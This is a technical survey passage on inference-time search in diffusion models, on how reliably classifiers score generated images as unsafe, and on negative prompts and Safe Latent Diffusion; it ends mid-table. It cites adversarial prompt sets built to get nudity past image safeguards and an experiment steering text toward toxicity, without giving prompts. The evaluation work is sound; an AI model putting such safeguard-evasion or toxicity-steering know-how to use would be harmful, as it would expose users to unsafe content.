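Extra denoising steps stop improving images after a few dozen. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, spent the additional computation on a search for better noise. Their main test used FLUX.1-dev, which needs 30 network passes per image, on the 200 prompts of DrawBench, with one final image per prompt. Each search had 2,880 passes, enough for 96 complete candidates, and could spend them in three ways:

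- Random search keeps the best of 96 independent images, which is best-of-N.
- Zero-order search tries small changes to one starting noise, moves to the best of them and repeats.
- Search over paths adds fresh noise to partly denoised images and continues from the most promising ones.

The scorers were CLIP, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, which rates visual quality without using the prompt. A fourth option, the ensemble, ranked the candidates under each scorer and picked the one with the best average rank. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash separately graded the images from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including how accurately they matched the prompt.

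| Scorer and search | Gemini grade | ImageReward | CLIP score | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 84.29 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 5.79 |
| Aesthetic, random | 86.04 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 6.38 |
| CLIP, random | 86.15 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 5.68 |
| ImageReward, random | 87.09 | 1.58 | 0.74 | 5.81 |
| Ensemble, random | 88.18 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 6.06 |
| Ensemble, zero-order | 87.25 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 5.99 |
| Ensemble, paths | 86.84 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 6.02 |

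Random search got the highest Gemini grade with every scorer. The two more sophisticated searches stay close to where they start, so they use part of their computation improving mediocre candidates. The grade rose by only about four points for nearly a hundred times the computation.

Search seems to make better use of computation on a small model. PixArt-Σ, a much smaller model than FLUX, reached FLUX's CLIP score and ImageReward with ensemble search, using roughly 9% of the computation FLUX needs for one image. The ensemble includes both scores, so the search optimized them directly. The Gemini grade is better evidence, and it also favoured PixArt-Σ, 85.62 to 84.29. But a model can be too small for this to work. On ImageNet, the smallest of three models started so far behind that search could not make up the difference.

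### Steering against best-of-N and fine-tuning

Singhal and colleagues ran Feynman-Kac steering with four particles on four versions of Stable Diffusion, using ImageReward as the reward, 100 denoising steps and $w=7.5$. They measured prompt fidelity with the GenEval benchmark, which checks whether an image shows the requested objects, colours, counts and positions. Their fine-tuned baselines were DPO models, trained on people's preferences between pairs of images, and a DDPO model, trained by reinforcement learning.

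| Model | One image | Fine-tuned, one image | Best of four | Steering, four particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.437 (DDPO) | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.467 (DPO) | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | not tested | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.557 | 0.581 (DPO) | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Drawing four images and keeping the best one (best-of-four) accounts for 77% to 97% of the gain from steering, depending on the model.

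Even this small advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in May 2026. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three random seeds and added their own trust-region method. All the search methods used ImageReward as the reward, and none optimized HPS, a different model of human preference.

| Method | Paths sampled | HPS | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 1 | 0.246 | 0.428 | 0.233 |
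| DPO fine-tune | 1 | 0.256 | 0.441 | 0.359 |
| Best-of-N | 4 | 0.267 | 0.599 | 0.750 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 4 | 0.261 | 0.553 | 0.718 |
| Best-of-N | 8 | 0.276 | 0.670 | 0.945 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 8 | 0.270 | 0.630 | 0.930 |
| Trust-region twisting | 8 | 0.270 | 0.601 | 0.979 |

Best-of-N beat Feynman-Kac steering on every measure at both budgets. Trust-region twisting won on ImageReward, the score used to steer it, but lost to best-of-eight on the other two measures. Its budget of eight paths also excludes training the small network that does the twisting. The absolute GenEval values differ between the two papers, so only comparisons within each paper are reliable. The choice of potential may explain part of the disagreement, since Singhal and colleagues found that it affects prompt fidelity.

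The DPO model looks weak in both tables partly because it produced one image while the search methods produced several. A fairer test would apply search to the fine-tuned model too. When Singhal and colleagues steered the DPO version of Stable Diffusion XL with four particles, its GenEval score rose from 0.581 to 0.676, above the steered base model's 0.649, though its ImageReward was lower, at 1.198 against 1.298. Ma and colleagues searched over 32 candidates with the same kind of model. Fine-tuning had raised its PickScore, a preference score, from 22.39 to 22.54, and search raised it to 23.54. The two approaches therefore combine well, but fine-tuning requires extra computation only once, while search multiplies the computation for every image.

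The fine-tuned baseline is also harder to define for newer models. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stability AI had already applied DPO to the large base models of Stable Diffusion 3. A user who searches with one of these models is therefore starting from a preference-tuned model. The 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't establish how much search adds to the best current systems.

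Gradient guidance did worse than particles in the one timed comparison. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it took 20 seconds per image and raised ImageReward from 0.187 to 0.668, but GenEval only from 0.44 to 0.45. Four particles without gradients took 8.1 seconds and reached 0.898 on ImageReward and 0.54 on GenEval. Using both took 55 seconds and reached 1.290 and 0.56, so adding gradients mostly raised ImageReward, the score they were optimizing. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues likewise found that searching for better starting noise with gradients had no significant advantage over gradient-free search, despite using more compute.

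### When the target is rare

Best-of-N works well when good images are common, because a few draws will probably include one. Steering has an advantage when they are rare, as an experiment with text suggests. Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model towards toxic language, which appeared in 0.3% of its outputs without steering. Steering with eight particles raised the share to 64.7%, whereas eight independent samples would include a toxic one only about 2.4% of the time. The experiment was meant to help developers find dangerous behaviour, but anyone who wants toxic text could use the same code.

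For images, Jain and colleagues tested their tree search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the 200 DrawBench prompts and ImageReward. It matched best-of-N with as little as a fifth of the network passes. Counting passes somewhat favours tree search, because the count doesn't reflect that tree search is harder to run in parallel.

PATHS, by Oh and colleagues, directly targets rare outcomes by searching for starting noise with chains at several temperatures. They tested it on placing objects in given boxes (50 prompts) and generating an exact number of objects (60 prompts), using FLUX.1-schnell, a model built to generate in few steps. Every method had 1,000 reward evaluations, half for finding the starting noise and half for sequential Monte Carlo. Their closest baseline runs four separate chains at the same temperature and keeps the best one.

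| Test | Four separate chains | PATHS |
|---|---|---|
| Complex layouts: layout score, higher is better | 0.265 | 0.266 |
| Complex layouts: ImageReward | 0.781 | 1.411 |
| Simple layouts: layout score | 0.428 | 0.450 |
| Simple layouts: ImageReward | 0.856 | 0.820 |
| Complex counts: counting error, lower is better | 2.463 | 1.725 |
| Simple counts: counting error | 0.763 | 0.963 |

Exchanging states between chains cut the error on complex counts by 30%, which supports the theory. On simple counts PATHS was worse than separate chains, as expected if those chains rarely get stuck. The layout results are harder to interpret. On complex layouts PATHS hardly improved the layout score it was steering by, and the twisted diffusion sampler placed objects slightly better on a separate measure of box overlap. The large gain was in ImageReward, and it rests on only 20 prompts. Oh and colleagues did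 not compare PATHS with an ordinary best-of-N that spends the whole budget on finished images, so how much PATHS gains over that is unknown.

### When the score stops tracking quality

A reward model approximates what people want, so a strong enough search finds images that score highly but that people don't want, a problem called reward over-optimisation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise notes that the benefit of extra computation in diffusion models depends on the quality of the evaluator.

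In the DrawBench table above, searching for a high aesthetic score slightly lowered the CLIP score, from 0.71 to 0.69, and searching for a high CLIP score slightly lowered the aesthetic score, from 5.79 to 5.68. The aesthetic predictor tends to give high scores to stylized pictures that drift from the prompt, while CLIP gives high scores to pictures that match the prompt at the expense of looks. The drop was clearer on T2I-CompBench, where Ma and colleagues used 1,800 prompts about colours, shapes, textures, positions and counts, with 64 candidates per search. Searching by aesthetic score lowered the texture result from 0.629 to 0.583, while searching by ImageReward raised it to 0.736.

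Over-optimisation can also be hard to notice when each image looks fine on its own. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues searched for images that a classifier confidently assigned to the right class. As the search grew, the Inception Score kept rising, but the images became less varied and FID worsened. Like the other per-image scores, the classifier cannot penalise a set for containing near-identical images.

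Another problem with gradient guidance is that it can push an image into states the model would never reach on its own. Jain and colleagues steered an unconditional CIFAR-10 model towards each of the dataset's ten classes, with a classifier's log-probability as the reward and 5,000 images per class. Their FID values are on a different scale from those in earlier tables, so they are useful only for comparing methods within this experiment.

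| Method | FID | Average log-probability of the class | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | 0.486 | −0.002 | 0.551 |
| Twisted diffusion sampler | 0.487 | −0.046 | 0.469 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 0.313 | −0.102 | 0.487 |
| DAS | 0.241 | −0.584 | 0.530 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 0.195 | −0.305 | 0.542 |

The classifier gave the images from gradient guidance a log-probability of −0.002, which corresponds to 99.8%. But those images were among the furthest from real photographs of the class, and many were unlike anything the base model would produce. This classifier gets only about 85% of CIFAR-10 images right, so probabilities near 100% for every image are a warning sign. The two particle methods with the lowest diversity had partly collapsed onto a few kinds of image.

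### Remedies that researchers have tested

Combining scorers helps when all of them suit the task. On DrawBench, the ensemble received the highest Gemini grade and, unlike the aesthetic or CLIP scorer alone, improved every measure. On T2I-CompBench, however, ImageReward alone beat the ensemble in all six categories, because the ensemble includes the aesthetic predictor, which scores images without using the prompt.

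Another remedy is to limit how far steering can move from the base model. Best-of-N does this automatically because it only chooses among images the model made without steering. Ma and colleagues contrast this with Clark and colleagues' experiments, in which extensive fine-tuning on an aesthetic or CLIP reward made the model produce a single high-reward kind of image. Search can still pick unrepresentative images, but in Ma and colleagues' tests it lowered the competing score by only about 2%.

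Steering methods need an explicit limit on how far they depart from the base model, and the KL penalty behind the reward-tilted distribution provides one if the sampler follows it. DAS, from Kim and colleagues, combines particles with gradients, as the twisted diffusion sampler does, and introduces the reward gradually. In the CIFAR-10 test, DAS had half the FID of the twisted diffusion sampler but a much lower classifier score. Diffusion Tree Sampling had the best FID and a middling classifier score.

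Jain and colleagues also compared steering with tree search on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 45 animal names as prompts and the aesthetic predictor as the reward. Feynman-Kac steering scored highest at every budget, but its images were visibly over-optimized on all the prompts. The search version of their tree scored lower but kept the animals faithful to the prompts, as one would hope given that it averages over branches. Jain and colleagues judged over-optimization by looking at the images themselves, so a blind comparison by outside raters would strengthen the evidence.

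Liang and Yu tested their target, which combines the KL penalty with extra weight on the worst outcomes, on Stable Diffusion with two rewards, aesthetic quality and image compressibility. They report better worst-case results than standard steering, with a competitive average. The method does not correct for a flawed reward model, because an artefact that scores highly does not count as a bad outcome.

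### The extra cost of scoring video and audio

Video and audio models also start from noise, so the same searches apply to them, with each candidate being a whole clip. All the experiments above generated images or text, so they don't establish how much search improves a clip, but their set-ups can be used to estimate one source of extra computation.

Counting network passes understates the compute required, because most scorers need pixels or sound, so a latent model has to decode each candidate before it can be scored. Scoring four particles at five points during sampling, as in the experiments of Singhal and colleagues, requires 20 decodings, against four for best-of-four. The extra compute is small for an image, but for a 49-frame clip it means decoding 980 frames instead of 196, and scoring them as well if the scorer works frame by frame. Scoring only a few frames takes less compute,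 but a scorer that processes single frames cannot detect flicker or impossible motion. Best-of-N therefore has a further advantage in video that comparisons at equal network passes leave out.

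## Tests of the classifiers that score images as unsafe

Safety tests of image generators, like reward search, depend on scoring models. A typical test produces thousands of images, more than most researchers can label by hand, so they run a classifier and report the share of images it flags. This share is called the unsafe rate, or the attack success rate when the prompts were written to defeat a safeguard. Nearly all published safety figures are calculated this way, and two classifiers can give very different figures for the same images.

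### How the common scorers work

NudeNet detects body parts in an image and gives each one a label, such as exposed buttocks, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers choose which labels count as nudity and how high the confidence must be. An image counts as unsafe if at least one detected part meets both criteria. NudeNet doesn't cover violence, hate or other kinds of harm.

Q16 is broader. It uses CLIP, the network behind the CLIP score, to turn an image into a vector. It leaves CLIP unchanged and adds two learned vectors, which act as prompts for morally positive and morally negative images. Q16 labels an image unsafe if its vector is closer to the negative prompt. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Q16 and NudeNet were both trained on real photographs, not generated images.

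Stable Diffusion's safety checker also uses CLIP. It compares the image's vector with stored vectors for 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude", "sex" and "porn", and flags the image if its vector is close enough to any of them. Its developers built it as a filter, but researchers can also use it to score images.

The newest scorers are vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and answer in text. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model fine-tuned for safety, rates an image as safe or unsafe and assigns it to one of nine categories. Other researchers give a general-purpose model a written rubric. This kind of scorer can take context into account, such as a person in a swimsuit being at the beach, but its answers depend on the wording of the rubric and on what the model already treats as unsafe. Qu and colleagues added a third version of their instruction that told the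 model to forget its own definition of unsafe images, in case the first two versions were not enough.

### Agreement with human labels

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, needed a scorer for 82,880 images from seven generators. Their prompts covered sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. To choose a scorer, two annotators labelled a random sample of 400 images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. Leng and colleagues then compared three classifiers with these labels:

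| Scorer | Agreement with the human labels | Images scored differently, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 59.0% | 164 |
| Unsafe Diffusion classifier | 73.5% | 106 |
| Moderation API | 89.2% | 43 |

The Unsafe Diffusion classifier is another CLIP-based model, trained on generated images, and the Moderation API is a commercial service. The checker's 59% agreement with the labels is poor, since a coin toss would agree about half the time. One likely reason is that the checker's concepts are largely sexual, while many of the test prompts were not.

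The agreement rate does not distinguish false alarms from misses. The true unsafe rate in the sample could be anywhere from about 11 percentage points below the measured rate, if all 43 of the API's errors were false alarms, to about 11 points above it, if all were misses.

People also disagree with each other. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people beyond what chance would produce:

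$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

The two annotators in Leng and colleagues' study agreed with a kappa of 0.786. If each marked about half of the images as unsafe, chance agreement would be 50%, and this kappa would mean that they gave the same label to about 89% of the images. The API therefore agreed with the final labels about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, so a better classifier would be hard to distinguish from it on this test.

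Agreement was lower in the larger study by Qu and colleagues. They collected 12,932 images, partly from the web and partly from Lexica, a gallery of generated images. Three of the researchers read definitions of 11 unsafe categories. Two of them labelled every image as safe, unsafe or not applicable, and the third voted where they disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people, was 0.47, which is moderate agreement. A classifier tested against such labels will seem to make errors on images that people disagree about.

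Qu and colleagues tested five conventional classifiers, including the three described above, and three vision-language models. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags). The average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, did best overall but missed some hateful symbols, such as neo-Nazi tattoos. NudeNet did worse on generated images than on photographs. Artistic renderings and grids of several pictures, both common in Lexica, disrupted the classifiers' predictions.

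*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to label images as safe, partial violation, full violation or not relevant. "Not relevant" is for images without the kind of content in question, such as a picture with no person in a test for nudity. Twenty people gave 1,662 labels using the same four options. The model matched the human label on 82.6% of 328 images. Agreement was 93.0% for sexual content and 90.0% for violence, but 78.6% for hate and 70.0% for harassment. Each category had only about 40 images, so the harassment figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. Qu and colleagues also found good results on sexual content and weak ones on harassment.

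Kil and colleagues also ran the judge on 672 pairs of images from MJ-Bench, a public test for such judges. For each pair, the judge scored both images from 1 to 10 to pick the safer one. When it preferred one image, it was right 94.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 41.8% when ties were counted as errors, because it gave both images the same score in more than half of the pairs. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 100% and 35.3%. These judges are reliable when one image is clearly worse, but they often miss smaller differences.

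### Two scorers on the same images

In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared NudeNet and LlavaGuard on the same images. They generated the images with FLUX.1-dev before and after retraining its text encoder to erase a concept. The prompts came from MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, three sets designed to get nudity past a safeguard. A LlavaGuard rating counted only if it fell under a category for sexually explicit content or nudity.

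| Prompt set | Model | NudeNet | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Undefended | 67.9% | 11.5% |
| MMA | After erasure | 12.2% | 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Undefended | 72.2% | 46.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | After erasure | 48.1% | 16.5% |
| P4D | Undefended | 58.7% | 20.7% |
| P4D | After erasure | 13.2% | 0.8% |

On the undefended MMA images, NudeNet's count was almost six times LlavaGuard's. Farashah and colleagues looked at images that NudeNet still flagged after erasure and found clothed people. NudeNet had responded to bare skin on the upper chest, midriff and shoulders. They suggest that FLUX's high resolution and realistic skin texture may trigger the detector more often than older models' images do. But without human labels for the whole set, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from NudeNet's false alarms and how much from nudity that LlavaGuard missed.

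The rate of images scored unsafe fell after erasure on all three prompt sets with both classifiers, but by different amounts. On Ring-A-Bell, it fell by a third with NudeNet and by almost two thirds with LlavaGuard. Without the defense, NudeNet's rates for MMA and Ring-A-Bell are within five points of each other, while LlavaGuard's rate for Ring-A-Bell is four times its rate for MMA.

Leng and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models that also generate images. Their main result, from the Moderation API, was that both Stable Diffusion models had lower unsafe rates than all five language models. They checked this by scoring the images again with the Unsafe Diffusion classifier, and the result held for most of the language models but not for Janus. On a set of long, detailed prompts, Janus had a rate of 31%, against 38% and 34% for the two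 Stable Diffusion models. Leng and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent, which is true of the overall pattern but not of every model.

### Broken images count as safe

A classifier that detects unsafe content labels an image of noise as safe. A safeguard therefore gets the same score whether it ruins the picture or replaces a nude figure with a clothed one, and a model that fails to follow the prompt gets that score too.

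Leng and colleagues measured the effect with 50 prompts taken from posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 50 harmless rewrites of them. Each model generated ten images per prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images, such as meaningless patches or illegible text, for 80.0% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones. The similar rates suggest that the prompts' style caused the damage, rather than the model blocking their content. The Moderation API scored 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. If 80% of a model's images were unreadable and 4% of all its images were unsafe, 20% of the readable ones would be unsafe.

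In an extreme case, both Stable Diffusion models had an unsafe rate of zero on the same study's Chinese prompts, because they could not interpret them and made damaged or unrelated images.

Kil and colleagues' rubric includes a "not relevant" label, and images given that label don't count as successes. On 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, the erasure method RECE produced no full violations, so counting only those would have given it a perfect score. But 45.6% of its images were not relevant, and only 54.4% counted as successes. The label doesn't measure image quality, since it also covers well-made pictures of the wrong thing. Partial violations count as successes, so the safety rate is the share of all images that are relevant and have no full violation.

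Farashah and colleagues found the same flaw in tests of celebrity erasure. A face recognizer gives a low score to an image with no face. ESD, a widely used erasure method, put a detectable face in only 66% to 74% of its images of the erased people, so some of its apparent success came from leaving out the face.

Standard benchmarks can hide classifiers' errors on unreadable images. Qu and colleagues removed 2,786 images their annotators had marked as not applicable, mostly because they were too blurred or garbled to judge, including 29% of the generated images from Lexica. Their F1 scores therefore measure performance only on readable images.

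In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) concluded that the common detectors and metrics are too unreliable to judge erasure methods. They built a new dataset of real and generated images, trained a classifier on it, and used that classifier to retest ten methods. Their framework scores how well a method removes the target content, preserves other content and maintains image quality. Most of the ten methods did poorly on at least one of these criteria.

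### Thresholds, labels and units

Papers that all use NudeNet may still not measure the same thing, because they can set different confidence thresholds. Suppose the most confident detections in four images have confidences of 0.30, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70. Three of the images count as unsafe at a threshold of 0.45, but only one does at 0.6. Farashah and colleagues use 0.6 for most tests in their paper but 0.45 for MMA, following earlier work. The lower threshold may explain part of the large gap between NudeNet and LlavaGuard on MMA, though the gap on P4D was still 38 points at 0.6.

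The unsafe rate also depends on which labels a study counts as nudity. NudeNet has labels for exposed feet, armpits and bellies, and a study that counts these will flag people in sandals or sleeveless tops. Leaving them out lowers the rate without any change to the images.

Papers also count different units. On I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users, Farashah and colleagues count the exposed body parts that NudeNet finds. Their method left 8 detections, a reduction of more than 99% compared with the original model. One image can contribute several detections, so this result can't be compared with a share of unsafe images.

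### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often a classifier errs, they can estimate the true rate from the measured one. Let $p$ be the true share of unsafe images, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe images that the classifier flags. The measured rate $m$ is

$$m = r\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose 5% of 1,000 images are unsafe, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. It flags 45 of the 50 unsafe images and 95 of the 950 safe ones, 140 in total. The measured unsafe rate is 14%, almost three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the flagged images are safe. Even a perfect safeguard would have a measured unsafe rate of 10%.

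Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{m-f}{r-f} = \frac{0.14-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 0.05$$

When unsafe images are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the corrected estimate a lot. The same measurement would give a true rate of 7.3% if the false-alarm rate were 8%, and 2.6% if it were 12%. The corrected estimate of 5% also has a standard error of about 4 points with 100 images and about 1.4 points with 1,000.

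A larger problem is that the error rates depend on the images, so rates measured on one set can't be applied to every other. If LlavaGuard's ratings in the FLUX test are correct, NudeNet flagged at least 64% of the safe images among the undefended MMA images, but about 12% of the safe ones after erasure. A correction based on the undefended images would therefore give a negative unsafe rate for the defended ones. To correct the figures properly, researchers would have to label a sample of images from every model and safeguard they compare.

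A good F1 score doesn't remove this problem, because precision depends on how common unsafe images are. A classifier with 90% recall and 10% false alarms has an F1 of 0.90 when half the images are unsafe, but only 0.47 when 5% are. About 40% of the images in UnsafeBench are unsafe, probably a much larger share than a model with a working safeguard would produce.

### Which comparisons hold up

The formula also implies that the measured rate rises with the true rate as long as recall is higher than the false-alarm rate. A comparison therefore ranks safeguards correctly, apart from chance, if they are all tested on the same prompts with one scorer at fixed settings, and the scorer's error rates are similar for all of them. But the measured differences between safeguards are smaller than the true ones. With 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, a safeguard that cuts the true rate from 50% to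 5% appears to cut it only to 14%.

Ranking safeguards by a scorer's results assumes that the scorer has similar error rates on each safeguard's images, which may not hold. A safeguard that garbles images or changes their style changes how often the scorer errs, and it can move up the ranking for that reason alone. A ranking is more convincing when a second scorer of a different kind gives the same order and the researchers report how many images are broken or irrelevant.

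Absolute rates from different papers are rarely comparable. On the MMA prompts, Farashah and colleagues report an attack success rate of 93.2% for undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, using NudeNet, while Kil and colleagues found full violations in 63.8% of the same model's images, using Qwen3-VL-8B. The change in rate that a defense produces can be just as hard to compare. On Ring-A-Bell, the erasure method UCE cut the rate from 98.1% to 21.5% in Farashah and colleagues' tests, but only from 50.6% to 49.4% in Kil and colleagues' tests. The choice of scorer probably doesn't explain this difference, because NudeNet tends to flag more images than a vision-language judge, yet it gave the lower rate for UCE. Differences in the prompts or in how each team set up UCE are more likely reasons, but the published rates alone aren't enough to separate them.

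## Benchmark tests of negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion

The classifiers in the last section can score any safeguard, and the simplest to score is a negative prompt. Unwanted content goes in a separate prompt because image models handle negation badly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 19th-century gentleman "without a mustache", whom Stable Diffusion almost always draws with one. Putting "a mustache" in the negative prompt works better, but the formula behind negative prompts has faults that matter more when the aim is safety.

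### Replacing the empty prompt

With a negative prompt, the network's prediction for the unwanted text, $\epsilon_n$, takes the place of the unconditional prediction $\epsilon_u$ in CFG:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_n + w\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_n) = w\,\epsilon_c-(w-1)\,\epsilon_n$$

At $w=7.5$, the sampler multiplies the prompt's prediction by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the negative prompt's prediction. This takes no more computation than ordinary CFG, but $w$ now sets both how closely the image follows the prompt and how strongly it avoids the unwanted content.

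Some papers keep the empty prompt and subtract a separate term, $k(\epsilon_n-\epsilon_u)$, which takes a third pass through the network. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) uses this form and calls it negative prompting when $k$ stays the same at every step. By Bayes' rule, subtracting the term amounts to aiming for the density

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(n|x)^k}$$

where $p(n|x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows the unwanted concept. Koulischer and colleagues object that this probability should be close to zero for most images, and dividing by something close to zero gives those images enormous weight. The result may not be a probability distribution at all.

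The Gaussian example from the proofs about CFG shows the problem. Let all images have variance 2 and images of the unwanted concept variance 1, both centred at 0. Their scores are $-x/2$ and $-x$, so the negative term pushes a sample away from the centre with strength $kx/2$. At $x=4$ the concept is about 55 times less likely than at the centre, yet the push is eight times as strong as at $x=0.5$, where the concept is very likely. Adding the model's own score gives a total of $-(1-k)x/2$. At $k=1$ this total is zero, so nothing pulls samples towards the centre. Above $k=1$ it pushes them outwards, with a strength that grows without limit as they move away.

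Koulischer and colleagues found the same failure in one-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians, where negative prompting missed the target distribution completely. They caution that it may be less severe in high dimensions. A milder form is easy to see in practice, since a negative prompt keeps changing an image even when the image never contained the unwanted thing.

### When the effect arrives

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, studied when negative prompts take effect. They ran Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps and recorded its cross-attention maps, which show where in the image each word of a prompt has influence. The map for "glasses" settled on a woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The network makes a separate prediction for each prompt,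 and the two interact only when the sampler subtracts one from the other. The map for the negative prompt therefore can't settle on the face until the ordinary prompt has produced one.

Ban and colleagues measured the delay by dividing the attention to the negative word by the attention to the related word in the ordinary prompt, averaging over ten random seeds for each of ten prompt pairs. The ratio peaked at step 5 for nouns and levelled off around step 10 for adjectives such as "ugly", once the object they describe had formed.

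A negative prompt that takes effect late leaves the object in place. In one example, the prompt's attention reached a potted plant between steps 4 and 7, and the plant disappeared. In another, it reached the object only at step 8, when the object was almost complete, and only fine details changed.

Applying the negative prompt too early can even produce the object it is meant to remove. When Ban and colleagues used "glasses" as a negative prompt for the first three steps only, the finished portrait had glasses, although the same starting noise without any negative prompt gave none. They call this reverse activation. They argue that subtracting, for example, a tower-shaped pattern from a plain background leaves a tower-shaped pattern, just as adding one would. The model then predicts a tower from that outline, and because predictions at neighbouring steps are strongly correlated, the object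 continues to form. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) uses the effect to generate unusual images, but it is a risk when negative prompts serve as a safeguard.

Ban and colleagues suggest applying the negative prompt only in the middle of sampling, which also preserves the background. Their timings come from ten prompt pairs on one model, so the best window probably differs between models.

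### Scaling the push by how present the concept is

Dynamic Negative Guidance, from Koulischer and colleagues, changes the target. Images that do not show the concept have a density proportional to $p(x)\,(1-p(n|x))$, which never divides by zero. Taking the gradient of its logarithm gives the usual negative term multiplied by a new factor:

$$\nabla\log p(x)-k\,\frac{p(n|x)}{1-p(n|x)}\,\big(\nabla\log p(x|n)-\nabla\log p(x)\big)$$

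When the concept has a probability of 1%, the factor is about 0.01 and the push almost disappears. At 50% the factor is 1, and at 90% it is 9.

The sampler needs $p(n|x)$ at every noise level, but no classifier is available for noisy images, so Koulischer and colleagues estimate it from the sampler's own path. They start from a small prior and, after each step, multiply the estimate by the ratio of the step's likelihood under the negative prompt's prediction to its likelihood under the unconditional one. If the prior is 1% and ten steps in a row are each 1.5 times as likely under the negative prompt, the estimate rises to 58%. The push away from the negative prompt is weak at first because the prior is low, which should reduce the risk of reverse activation.

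The density-ratio rule of Liao and colleagues, one of the schedules that vary guidance with the sample's position, was derived separately but gives the same formula in this setting. If the distribution to follow is the unconditional model and $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ equals the prior probability of the concept, the guidance strength in their rule is exactly $p(n|x)/(1-p(n|x))$.

In a one-dimensional test with exact probabilities, Dynamic Negative Guidance matched the results of using CFG to guide samples towards the wanted clusters. Koulischer and colleagues also used it to remove single classes from models of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and report better safety, class balance and image quality than the baselines. In Stable Diffusion, the push away from the negative prompt stayed active when that prompt was related to the ordinary one and dropped to zero when it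 was unrelated.

The method is most sensitive to errors in its estimate when the concept is clearly present. Raising the estimate from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the factor, from 49 to 99, and *Concept Removal Guidance* criticizes the method for amplifying estimation errors in this way. *VSF* (2025) points out that the strength changes over the steps but is the same everywhere in the image. In a picture of a park with one naked figure, the method applies the same strength to the trees as to the figure.

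### Safe Latent Diffusion, step by step

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), from Schramowski and colleagues, is older than these analyses and varies the push across the image instead. It describes what to avoid in one fixed text of 20 terms, which runs from hate, harassment and violence through nudity, blood, drug use and weapons to cruelty. The user's own negative prompt remains free. Each denoising step then goes as follows:

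1. Run the network three times, with an empty text, with the prompt and with the unsafe text. This gives $\epsilon_u$, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_S$, and takes half as much computation again as CFG.
2. For every element of the latent, compute the difference $d=\epsilon_c-\epsilon_S$. If $d$ is at or above a threshold $\lambda$, leave that element alone.
3. For the other elements, set a scale $\mu$ from the size of $s_S\,d$, where $s_S$ is a large constant.
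4. Form the safety term $\gamma=\mu\,(\epsilon_S-\epsilon_u)+s_m\nu$, where $\nu$ is a running average of earlier safety terms, called momentum. Then update $\nu$ with weight $\beta_m$ on its old value.
5. After a warm-up of $\delta$ steps, use $\epsilon_u+w\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u-\gamma)$ as the noise prediction. During the warm-up, use ordinary CFG while the momentum builds up.

The threshold is meant to select elements where the prompt leads towards the unsafe concept, but the test is crude because $d$ is signed. The threshold selects an element if the prompt's prediction is far below the unsafe one, but not if it is equally far above.

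The warm-up leaves out safety guidance during the early steps, which fits what Ban and colleagues later found. Momentum strengthens the guidance on elements that it keeps pushing in the same direction. If the safety term points the same way at every step, it settles at $1/(1-s_m)$ times its size without momentum, which is double at $s_m=0.5$.

Schramowski and colleagues offer four presets, meant for sampling with around 50 steps:

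| Preset | Warm-up steps $\delta$ | Scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum $s_m$ | $\beta_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | none |
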